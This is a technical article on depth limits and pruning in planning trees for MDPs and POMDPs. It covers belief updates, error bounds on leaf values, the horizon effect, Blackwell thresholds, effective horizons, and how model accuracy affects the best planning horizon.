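# Depth limits and pruning in planning trees of actions and outcomes

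## Planning trees of actions and outcomes

A planning tree lays out the futures an agent could bring about, as far as its model of the world can predict them. Its levels alternate between actions the agent could take and outcomes, which are what the agent might observe after each action. The model assigns a probability to each outcome. Each outcome then branches into the actions available to the agent at that point, and so on down the tree. The agent works out how good each branch is and takes the best action at the top. Engineers use such trees to steer robots and to warn pilots of collisions, and some neuroscientists use them to model how animals plan.

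With unlimited time, the method is as good as its model. But the number of branches multiplies with every step of lookahead, and *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021) notes that an exhaustive search is infeasible for most practical problems. The agent has to leave part of the tree unexplored, which can change the action it chooses.

### States, outcomes and beliefs

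The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that knows the state gains nothing from remembering how it got there.

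The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. If the process has no fixed end, the sum of rewards could be infinite. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, prevents this by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that the discounted sum also equals the undiscounted sum the agent should expect if the run stops with probability 1 − γ at every step.

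An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, which isn't true of many agents. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, and that may be almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. The robot's problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of possible outcomes (called observations in the POMDP literature) and the probability of each one, given the action and the state it leads to.

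Such a robot cannot choose its action by looking up the state. It could go by its whole history of actions and outcomes, but that record gets longer at every step. The standard solution is a belief state: the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states, given what it has seen and done. After taking action a and seeing outcome o, the agent updates its old belief b in two steps. It pushes b through the transition probabilities T, which yields a prediction of where it is now. Then it multiplies the predicted probability of each state s′ by the probability O of seeing o there, and rescales so that everything sums to 1:

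b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The divisor is the probability the agent gave to o before seeing it. The planning tree needs the same number on the branch for o.

A small example from the same paper illustrates the update. Four squares lie in a row and the third is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival; the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, but the robot stays where it is if a wall blocks it. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is informative because a robot on square 2 would probably have reached it.

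The belief state holds everything in the history that bears on the future. So a POMDP is itself an MDP whose states are beliefs, and each outcome moves the agent from one belief to another. An agent that stores only the most probable state loses track of how unsure it is. For example, a lost robot may do best to stop and ask for directions, but it would have no reason to ask if it treated its best guess about its location as certain.

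### Working backwards from the leaves

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) surveys planners that grow a tree from the agent's current belief. The agent picks one action at each belief, but it has to allow for every outcome of each action it considers.

Write V(b, d) for the value of belief b with d steps left to plan, and Q(b, a, d) for the value of taking action a there and choosing as well as possible afterwards. R(b, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from a, averaged over the states it might be in. Then:

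Q(b, a, d) = R(b, a) + γ × Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b′, d − 1)

V(b, d) = maxₐ Q(b, a, d)

The agent calculates values from the bottom of the tree to the top. When d reaches 0, it uses a leaf value, an estimate of the value of everything below that point, which may be zero. One level up, it averages over outcomes to get the value of each action, then uses the value of the best action as the value of the belief. It repeats this until it reaches the root. This is Bellman's equation, the basic recursion of sequential decision theory, with beliefs in place of states.

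The maximum over second actions is inside the average over first outcomes because the agent picks its second action after seeing the first outcome, and can pick differently for different outcomes.

### Safe, Risky and Inspect

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand. The agent has three actions:

- Safe pays 1 and ends the episode.
- Risky pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −1000 with probability 0.05, and ends the episode.
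- Inspect costs 1 and reveals which of the two results Risky would give. The agent then chooses Safe or Risky.

In POMDP terms there are two hidden states, one in which Risky pays 10 and one in which it pays −1000, and the agent starts with belief 0.95 and 0.05. Inspect leaves the state as it was and turns the belief into certainty. With no discounting (γ = 1), the recursion gives:

Safe = 1

Risky = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5

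Inspect = −1 + 0.95 × max(1, 10) + 0.05 × max(1, −1000) = −1 + 9.5 + 0.05 = 8.55

Inspect is best by a wide margin. The full plan is to inspect, then take Risky if the news is good and Safe if it is bad. This calculation leaves out discounting. With discounting, Inspect is worth −1 + 9.55γ, which still beats Safe for any γ above about 0.21.

All of Inspect's value comes from how the agent uses the result. If inspecting carried no penalty, it would be worth 9.55, compared with 1 for the best alternative, so the agent should accept a penalty of up to 8.55 to inspect.

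An agent that compared only fixed sequences of actions would miss this. "Inspect, then Safe" comes to 0 and "Inspect, then Risky" to −41.5, so plain Safe would look best. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) explains that most models in active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, had compared such sequences. However, those models scored the sequences by expected free energy, which counts information as valuable in itself.

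The most similar published problem is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 but identifies the correct door only 85 percent of the time. Opening a door at random is worth −45. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that it is there, and opening the right-hand door is still worth only 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. After hearing it twice on the left and never on the right, the probability is about 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. Over an unlimited horizon, the best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is accurate only 65 percent of the time, the difference has to be five. Inspect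 is equivalent to listening with perfect accuracy, so the agent needs to do it only once.

### How fast the tree grows

The Safe/Risky/Inspect tree has seven leaves: one under Safe, two under Risky and four under Inspect. It is this small because two of the three actions end the episode. In general, an agent with |A| actions and |O| outcomes per action has (|A| × |O|)^d paths to consider at depth d. Three actions with two outcomes each make 36 paths at depth 2, 7,776 at depth 5 and about 60 million at depth 10. Because the agent also has to compute a new belief at each node, Ross and colleagues put the total work at the number of paths times the square of the number of states.

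No planner that learns about the world only by querying a simulator can avoid exponential growth with depth on every problem. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) prove this in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. Their MDP is a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and nothing anywhere else. Finding that leaf takes on the order of 2^H queries. The example is artificial, since no node carries any hint of where the reward is. Most problems people care about do offer hints, and pruning relies on them even though they can be wrong.

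When there are few states, the agent can plan without building a tree. Many paths through the tree lead to the same state, and the best course from that state with a given number of steps left does not depend on the path taken to reach it. Dynamic programming therefore stores one value per state. It computes the value of every state with one step left, uses those values to compute the values with two steps left, and so on. With 1,000 states and three actions, each round takes at most 3 million operations, so going from ten steps to twenty only doubles the computation. The tree with six branches per step grows 60 million times larger when its depth increases from ten to twenty. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) compares a scheme of this kind with the forward tree search of Friston and colleagues.

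Planning is harder under partial observability because the "states" are now beliefs, and there are infinitely many of them. Exact methods for POMDPs exist, but finding the best plan over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems. The problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon. Searching forward from the current belief has the advantage of considering only beliefs the agent could reach.

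### Where to cut, and what replanning can repair

An agent can limit the search in four ways. It can stop at a fixed depth, called the planning horizon, and assign values to the leaves there. Errors in those values affect the root less when the horizon is deeper. The agent can also skip outcomes, typically those the model gives a probability below some threshold, and stop searching beneath actions it seems unlikely ever to choose. Friston and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1/16 for both outcomes and actions. Finally, the agent can end the whole search when time runs out or when more searching seems unlikely to change the decision.

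Exact pruning discards only branches that provably cannot change which action the agent chooses. For example, if the agent has established that one action has a value of at least 8 and another has a value of at most 5, it can discard everything under the second without knowing its exact value. Approximate pruning discards branches that could change the choice, accepting that risk to save computation. The 2022 textbook chapter *Online Planning* describes an example of each. Branch and bound compares upper and lower limits on value, as in the example above. It gives the same result as the full search, though in the worst case it saves no work. Sparse sampling looks at a few randomly drawn next states instead of all of them. It always saves work when there are more possible next states than draws, but it can give the wrong answer.

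A companion chapter, *Online Belief State Planning*, explains that branch and bound gives the same result as a full search to the same depth with the same leaf values. Exact pruning therefore doesn't correct errors caused by too shallow a depth or poor leaf values.

Most planners also limit the harm from cuts by replanning, or receding horizon planning. They take the plan's first action, observe the outcome, update the belief and search again from there. Some keep the part of the old tree that lies under the new belief so that they can reuse the earlier work. A mistake far down the tree does no harm unless it changes the first action, because by the time the agent gets that far, it will have searched again and will know which outcomes happened. *Online Planning* notes that for some problems a quite shallow search is enough for this reason.

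For other problems, replanning does not make up for a short horizon. The chapter's example is a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. With a 10-second horizon, the system gives advice only in the last 10 seconds. Even if it replans every second, this is too late to be safe, because the aircraft responds slowly and the other aircraft's behaviour is uncertain. A 20-second horizon does better but sometimes still alerts later than one would like, and extending the horizon beyond 40 seconds brings no further benefit. Replanning only helps if the agent still has good options when it notices the problem. Safe and Risky both end the episode, so an agent that wrongly picks either of them cannot replan.

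## Stopping the search at a fixed depth

The simplest way to keep a planning tree finite is to stop every branch at the same depth H. If the model is exact and the agent skips nothing above that depth, only the leaf values can be wrong. How much they affect the agent's choice of action depends on how much of their error reaches the root.

### From the leaves to the root

Let V*(b) be the true value of belief b, meaning the discounted reward the agent would expect from there if it always chose perfectly. Suppose every leaf value is within ε of V*. One level up, the agent averages leaf values over outcomes, which keeps the error within ε, and discounts the result by one step, which reduces the bound to γε. The immediate reward adds no error because the model is exact. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase the bound either, because if every action's value is off by at most γε, so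 is the largest of them. Each level multiplies the bound by γ, so the action values at the root are off by at most γ^H × ε.

In the worst case, the search undervalues the best action by γ^H ε and overvalues another by the same amount. The agent may then choose an action whose true value is up to 2γ^H ε below the best. If the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2γ^H ε, the agent chooses it despite the errors.

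An agent that replans can make a mistake of this size at every step. Let D be the largest total loss it can suffer from any starting belief. That loss is made up of the loss from the present choice and the loss from the next step onwards, which is at most D, discounted once:

D ≤ 2γ^H ε + γD

D ≤ 2γ^H ε ÷ (1 − γ)

The result is old. Mastin and Jaillet credit Singh and Yee with bounding the loss caused by a bounded error in the value function. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) gives the one-step version, 2γξ/(1 − γ), where ξ is the error in the values one step ahead. Searching H steps shrinks that error to γ^(H−1) ε, and substituting this for ξ gives the formula above. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves a similar bound directly for belief states. An agent that looks one step ahead using either an upper or a lower limit on value loses at most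 ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), provided the two limits are never more than ε apart.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound of 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H) for an exact model and a perfect search. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is nearly ten times lower than the same bound with 1 − γ in the denominator. It applies to an agent that carries out all H steps of a plan before searching again, because that agent makes one mistake per H steps. An agent that replans after every step can do worse than this bound.

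For example, suppose an endless corridor has a door at every step. Walking on to the next door gives a reward of −c, while going through a door, and anything the agent does behind it, gives 0. The agent should take the first door. But its leaf values are too high by ε just inside a door and too low by ε everywhere else. If it searches two steps ahead, taking the door now leads to a leaf further inside, for a total of −γ²ε. Walking on and taking the next door leads to a leaf just inside, for a total of −c + γ²ε. If c is less than 2γ²ε, the agent walks on. It faces the same comparison at every door, so it walks on forever and loses c/(1 − γ) in total, which approaches 2γ²ε/(1 − γ) as c approaches 2γ²ε. If it had carried out both steps of its first plan, it would have lost only c.

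### Depth against leaf quality

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can collect at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If it values every leaf at zero, it underestimates each one by between 0 and 100. Because it overestimates no leaf, no action looks better than it is, and the bound doesn't need the factor of 2. The loss from a single choice is then at most 100 × 0.99^H, which first falls below 1 at depth H = 459.

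If the agent's leaf values are accurate to within 5 in either direction, the loss from a single choice is at most 2 × 5 × 0.99^H, so a depth of 230 keeps it below 1. At this discount factor, halving the leaf error reduces the required depth by about 69 steps. Keeping the loss over the whole run below 1 takes a deeper search, since the agent can err at every step. The required depth is 917 with leaf values of zero and 688 with the more accurate values.

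No agent could search such trees exhaustively. With six branches per step, a tree of depth 230 has about 10^179 paths. This is the worst case, and many problems need far less depth, but it shows why people who build planners put so much work into leaf values.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to define an "η-effective horizon", the depth beyond which rewards can change the total by at most η. The paper rescales the total to be at most 1. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the horizon is again 459 steps.

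Extra computation elsewhere in a planner does not make up for searching too shallowly. *Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) analyses a planner that estimates probabilities by sampling. With discount factor γ and search depth H, the planner's guarantee holds only if 2γ^H, multiplied by a factor for the scale of the values, is smaller than the loss the user will accept. If H is too small to meet this condition, the guarantee fails however many samples the planner takes.

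Without discounting, γ^H is 1 and leaf errors reach the root at full size. Depth still helps if the search reaches the end of the episode, and it can also reduce how many times errors accumulate. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers an episode of T steps and an agent that looks h steps ahead. The agent uses stored values that it computed in blocks of h steps, with an error of up to ε per block. The loss is at most 2(T/h)ε, so doubling the lookahead halves the bound, whereas discounting shrinks leaf errors exponentially with depth.

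### One step of search picks Safe

In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, an agent that looks one step ahead and sets its leaves to zero gets these values:

Safe = 1

Risky = −40.5

Inspect = −1 + 0 = −1

The agent picks Safe, which is worth 1, over Inspect, whose true value is 8.55, and so gives up 7.55. The search stops after the agent pays for the information but before the agent can use it. Searching one step deeper fixes this completely because the problem is only two steps deep.

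A better leaf value would also fix it. The situation after inspecting is worth 9.55 on average, and any estimate above 2 makes Inspect look better than Safe, so the estimate could be more than 7 too low and the agent would still choose correctly.

Zero is not a neutral estimate here, because Safe and Risky end the episode before reaching a leaf. Adding the same constant to every leaf therefore changes the value of Inspect alone, whereas it would usually change all actions equally and not affect the choice. An agent that underestimates leaf values will tend to end episodes early, and one that overestimates them will tend to prolong episodes.

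### The horizon effect

A depth limit can also lead to disaster. In a variant of the example, Risky always gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the bad result is a loss of 1010 one step later, still with probability 0.05. Risky is still worth 10 − 50.5 = −40.5, but a one-step search values it at 10 and picks it.

Chess programmers knew this problem well, and Hans Berliner named it the horizon effect in 1973. A chess program's tree alternates its own moves with its opponent's, and the program scores the leaves with a rough rule such as counting the pieces. Suppose a program searches six plies (single moves by either side) and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If it sacrifices a rook first, the opponent has to respond, and the queen falls on the eighth ply instead. Because the search stops at six, the program appears to lose only a rook in that line, so it plays the sacrifice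 and then loses the queen as well.

The same thing happens in Go, where a player can keep doomed stones alive for many moves by extending them. Each extension pushes the capture past the depth limit and adds to the stones the opponent will eventually take. Berliner also described an opposite error that people had largely overlooked, in which a program takes a gain too early because the later gain, though often better, lies beyond the limit.

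The program does so badly because it searches for the best-looking leaf. If some leaves are scored too high because a loss lies just past them, the program will tend to choose those leaves. Any action that delays a loss creates more of them. A deeper search catches this sacrifice, but another may delay the loss past the new limit.

The classic remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its depth limit, it scores the position only if it is quiet, meaning that no available move would change the score sharply. Otherwise it keeps searching, usually through forcing moves only, such as captures and checks, until it reaches a quiet position or a second limit. In the chess example, the position after six plies is not quiet because the queen is under threat, so the program plays out the capture before scoring the position.

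The remedy works only if the program knows which moves to follow. If it extends its search only for captures, it can miss an endless series of checks that turns a won game into a draw. In games where the score swings constantly, such as Reversi, the extension can take up a large share of the computing time. In the running example, the situation after Inspect is not quiet, since the available actions differ in value by 9 after good news and by 1001 after bad. A rule that extended the search there would find the right answer. More general rules for varying the depth are part of the question of when to stop searching.

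### Terminal values in control

Engineers who control robots and vehicles by replanning call the method model predictive control. They call the leaf value a terminal value, and it is increasingly learned from experience.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical design. A neural network steers an agent towards a goal. Before each action, the system simulates whether a simple backup policy, such as braking hard, could still keep the agent safe afterwards. If it could not, a planner takes over and looks for the sequence of n actions that maximises

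the discounted rewards over n steps + γⁿ × the learned value of the last state and action

In an illustration by Banerjee and colleagues, the agent can go round an obstacle on either side, and both routes earn about the same reward within the planning horizon. Past the horizon, one route runs through a puddle that reduces the reward. The search does not reach the puddle, but the learned value reflects it, so the planner takes the dry route. They also prove a bound on what the agent loses during these recoveries, and the bound shrinks exponentially with n. The network learns from the planner's recoveries too, which helps improve the values used in later plans.

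The planner relies on the backup policy for safety, not on the learned value. It accepts a plan only if the backup policy could rescue the agent from the states along the way. If the value estimate is wrong, the agent may drive through a puddle, but it won't reach a state where a crash is unavoidable. This division is sensible because losing a little reward to an error in the terminal value is much easier to tolerate than missing a collision past the horizon.

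On 13 benchmark tasks, the system had to override the network 76 percent less often than an earlier method that used only the backup policy, and it earned 29 percent more reward. Because these figures compare whole systems, we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the terminal value and how much from having a planner at all.

### Problems where shallow planning loses little

The γ^H bound does not depend on the problem's structure. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), Jiang, Singh and Tewari asked which features of a problem make a short horizon safe even when the model is exact. They shortened the horizon by planning with a discount factor γ lower than γₑ, the one used to evaluate the result, which is a softer limit than a fixed depth. A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for 0.9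 and 100 for 0.99.

Two of their measures matter most here, and Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, set them out together:

- Value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states when the agent acts optimally for γ. If κ is small, it hardly matters where the agent ends up.
- Action variation, δ, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It is 0 if actions have no influence on the next state, and 2 if two actions can lead to entirely different states.

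The loss from planning with γ is at most

(δ/2) × κ × (γₑ − γ) ÷ [(1 − γₑ) × (1 − γₑ(1 − δ/2))]

If either measure is zero, the agent loses nothing by looking only at immediate rewards. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a product recommendation system. If today's recommendation doesn't affect which ones will work tomorrow, the system can treat each recommendation as a separate problem.

However, δ must be very small to lower the bound much. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at its maximum of 9κ when δ is 2. It is still 8.3κ when δ is 0.2, meaning that actions shift at most a tenth of the probability. It falls to about half its maximum only when actions shift around 1 percent of the probability, because even slight influences add up over a hundred steps. A low κ is more useful, since the bound is proportional to κ.

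The running example meets neither condition. After inspecting, the agent's prospects are worth 10 or 1, depending on what it learns, and the choice between Inspect and Safe determines whether the agent has another decision to make.

Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by measuring action variation only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. They also extend both measures to partially observable problems by replacing states with summaries of the agent's history. They focus mainly on models learned from limited data, where a shorter horizon can improve the result.

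### Where the best policy stops changing

As the discount factor γ rises towards 1, distant rewards count for more and the best policy may change. In a finite MDP these changes eventually stop, because some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, as Blackwell proved in 1962. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that there is also a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, such that any policy optimal for a discount factor above it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

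The changes stop because the value of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is a last value of γ below 1 at which the values of two policies cross, and beyond it the ranking of policies from each state stays the same.

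Lowering the discount factor and cutting the tree are different operations, even though people describe both as shortening the horizon. In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, the only crossing is at a discount factor of about 0.21, where Inspect overtakes Safe. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, that is a horizon of less than 1.3 steps, but a search that values its leaves at zero needs a depth of 2 to choose Inspect.

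Searching deeper can make the choice worse until the search passes the last depth at which the best action changes. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, two of the actions can be called Now and Later. Now gives a reward of 1 immediately. Later gives 0 immediately, 6 after one step and −8 after two. Now is better when the discount factor γ is below 1/4, Later is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and Now is better again above 1/2. The choice also switches back and forth as the depth limit increases. With γ = 0.9 and leaves valued at zero, a one-step search correctly picks Now. A two-step search picks Later, which is worth 5.4 at that depth. A three-step search includes the −8, which lowers Later's value to −1.08, so it picks Now again. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the best action can alternate any number of times as γ rises, so an agent can't conclude that it has searched far enough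 just because its choice has stayed the same for a few steps.

Knowing that a threshold exists is less useful because the threshold isn't reliably low. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit on it from the number of states and the precision of the numbers in the model. For a problem with two states, probabilities and rewards in tenths, and no reward larger than 1, the threshold could be so close to 1 under their formula that the horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 10^22 steps. A tree search could not solve such a problem efficiently, although linear programming still can.

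*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) extends the analysis to two-player games and improves on the 2023 limit. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve it further by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They also cite proofs that, for some problems with n states and chance outcomes, the horizon must be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million steps for 60 states. But 8Wn³ steps are enough if outcomes are certain, rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, and only the long-run average matters.

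### The effective horizon

Computers learn to do well on many long problems, even though worst cases like these suggest that such problems should be nearly unsolvable. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) explain part of this gap by asking how far an agent would have to search if it estimated each leaf's value very crudely, as the average reward from playing at random from there to the end.

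Their algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, plays m random continuations from the end of each, and averages the total rewards. It commits to the first action of the best sequence, moves on one step and repeats. With A actions and an episode of T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps of play, which equals T² × A^(k + log m), where the logarithm is to base A. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log m for which the algorithm finds the optimal policy at least half the time, so it accounts for both the search depth and the sampling needed for accurate estimates at the end of each sequence.

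Suppose every correct action earns 1, but the agent receives the sum only at the end of the episode. A search that values its leaves at zero would have to reach the end to find any reward. Random continuations reach the end, and on average they score higher after a correct action than after a wrong one, so one step of search is enough and the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

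Random play gives a poor estimate of Inspect's value in the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between Safe and Risky after inspecting would average 5.5 following good news and −499.5 following bad. The estimate for Inspect would then be −20.75, and a one-step search would still pick Safe. Random continuations undervalue any situation in which one careless action is ruinous, even if a competent agent would never take that action.

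To measure effective horizons in practice, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states and rewards for 155 deterministic problems taken from Atari games, Procgen game levels and MiniGrid puzzles. Some have tens of millions of states. In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under random play behaves optimally. They then trained PPO and DQN, two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error without planning. PPO found the optimal policy in 80 of those 104 problems and in only 15 of the other 51.

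The effective horizon also predicted how long training would take. Its rank correlation with PPO's training time was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula and 0.69 for a measure that ignores all rewards past a fixed window. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10^25. When the researchers altered the rewards to make the puzzles easier to learn, the effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's training time better than the fixed-window measure did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20), but it did worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

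Calculating an effective horizon requires the full table of the problem, so an agent can't use it to choose a search depth in advance. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, where an algorithm applies what it learned in one state to similar ones.

The first study covered only problems without chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added chance by making each of the 155 problems repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. A fixed sequence of actions no longer works, so the paper's new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to estimate the value of random play and then applies up to four steps of the Bellman recursion to that estimate. In more than half of the problems, acting on the random-play values alone still closed at least 95 percent of the gap between the worst and best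 possible returns. SQIRL solved 69 problems, against 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for the earlier algorithm. It solved 85 percent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that neither solved.

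## Shorter horizons when the model is inaccurate

The depth bounds in the previous section assume that the agent's model is exact. Most agents have to estimate their model from experience, and planning further ahead with an estimated model can lead to a worse choice. To predict ten steps ahead, an agent feeds its prediction for the first step back into the model to get the second, and so on. Each prediction carries over earlier errors and adds its own, which researchers call compounding error.

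In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, suppose that when Risky would yield −1000, the inspection wrongly gives a good result half the time. The agent has watched 20 inspections. Only one involved a bad state, which the inspection happened to detect, so the agent models inspection as perfect. A two-step search still values Inspect at 8.55 and picks it. But the agent will take Risky after any good result, so the true value of Inspect is 8.55 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 1001, or about −16.5. A one-step search picks Safe, which is worth 1. Looking only one step ahead lost the agent 7.55 when the model was exact, but here it gains about 17.5.

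A shorter horizon helps only if the model's error is large and lies beyond that horizon. If the inspection missed fewer than about 15 percent of bad states, Inspect would still be the better choice. A short horizon also wouldn't protect against an error in the first step, such as an underestimate of Risky's chance of disaster.

### The guidance discount factor

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain the effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using the same two discount factors as the bound on shallow planning. The evaluation discount factor γₑ is given as part of the problem, and the agent chooses the guidance discount factor γ that it plans with. The agent estimates a model from data, computes the policy that would be optimal if that model were exact and the discount factor were γ, and follows that policy in the real environment. The planning loss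 is the amount by which the policy's value in the real environment, calculated with γₑ, falls short of the best possible policy's value, at the starting state where this gap is largest.

With an exact model, the only reason to set γ below γₑ is to save computation. With an estimated model, the agent risks overfitting. In machine learning generally, a program that picks the best of many candidates on a small data set will often pick one that fits the noise, and giving it fewer candidates reduces the danger. A planner's candidates are policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that γ controls how many there are. Hold the states, actions and rewards fixed, allow any transition probabilities at all, and count the policies that could turn out to be optimal:

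- At γ = 0 there is exactly one, as long as no state has a tie for the highest reward. Only the immediate reward counts, so the transition probabilities make no difference.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, as long as the highest reward is not available in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

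Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some world. For example, a policy that is optimal in one world with γ = 0.9 is also optimal with γ = 0.99 in a slower version of that world, which stays where it is with probability 10/11 (about 0.91) at each step and otherwise moves as before. Every policy in the slower world is worth exactly ten times what it was worth in the original, so the ranking of policies is the same.

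For γ near 1, the proof uses a world with two states that the agent can never leave, one of which gives more reward per step than the other. In every other state, the action that the chosen policy prescribes leads to the better of these two states, and any other action leads to the worse one. The permanent difference in reward eventually outweighs any immediate difference, so the policy is optimal whichever actions it prescribes in those other states.

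### What the bound trades off

Jiang and colleagues then bound the planning loss. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and Rmax, and that it estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of every action in every state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal for γ. With probability at least 1 − p, the planning loss is at most the sum of two costs:

Horizon cost = Rmax × (γₑ − γ) ÷ [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)]

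Model cost = [2Rmax ÷ (1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2|S||A|N ÷ p) ÷ 2n)

An agent that looks less far ahead than it should can lose reward even with an exact model. This loss is at most Rmax/(1 − γₑ) − Rmax/(1 − γ), the largest amount by which the total reward could shrink when the discount factor drops from γₑ to γ. The bound is zero when the two discount factors are equal.

The loss from model error arises because the agent estimates the value of the next state as an average over n samples. The error in this average is proportional to the largest possible value, Rmax/(1 − γ), and to 1/√n. The agent makes a similar error at every later step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The 2 has the same source as in the depth bounds. The logarithm appears because considering more policies makes it more likely that at least one estimate is badly off by chance.

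With γₑ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the bound's horizon term from 0 to 90 and divides its model-error term by at least 100. More data shrinks only the model-error term, so the γ that minimises the bound moves up towards γₑ.

The bound is much too loose for choosing γ in practice. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95 percent confidence, planning with γ = 0.99 takes about 270,000 samples of each action in each state before the bound falls below 100, which is the most any policy could lose. At least in a problem this small, the number of policies also affects the bound less than the overfitting argument suggests, and compounding error matters more. Going from 1 policy to 1,024 raises the model-error term by a factor of about 1.4, while the (1 − γ)² in its denominator, which reflects compounding error, can change it by a factor of 10,000.

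Jiang and colleagues also prove a version of their result for agents that must estimate the rewards. Counting the policies that could be optimal does not work there, because with arbitrary rewards any policy could be optimal at any γ. They replace the count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They did not prove that this complexity rises with γ, but it did on average in 10,000 random problems.

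### A thousand random problems

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states, mean rewards were between 0 and 1, and γₑ was 0.99. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 data sets of 5 trajectories, and as many of 10, 20 and 50, with ten random actions per trajectory. They estimated a model from each data set by counting, planned in it exactly with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and measured the loss in the true MDP.

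In the problem the researchers plot as typical, the loss was U-shaped, rising when the planning horizon was too short or too long. With more data, the loss fell and the bottom of the U moved towards longer horizons. The best γ rose with the amount of data on average across all 1,000 problems, and in almost every individual problem. A related test shows the link to overfitting. A higher γ always looked better when the researchers scored each policy inside the learned model, but beyond some point it gave worse results when they scored the same policies in the true problem.

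The average best γ stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, although the evaluation horizon was 100. I would not conclude much from those particular values.

Several values of γ often lead to the same policy, and the researchers broke ties at random. Random picks among the eleven candidates would also average 0.5. Short horizons also suit these problems because each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so its influence fades within a few steps.

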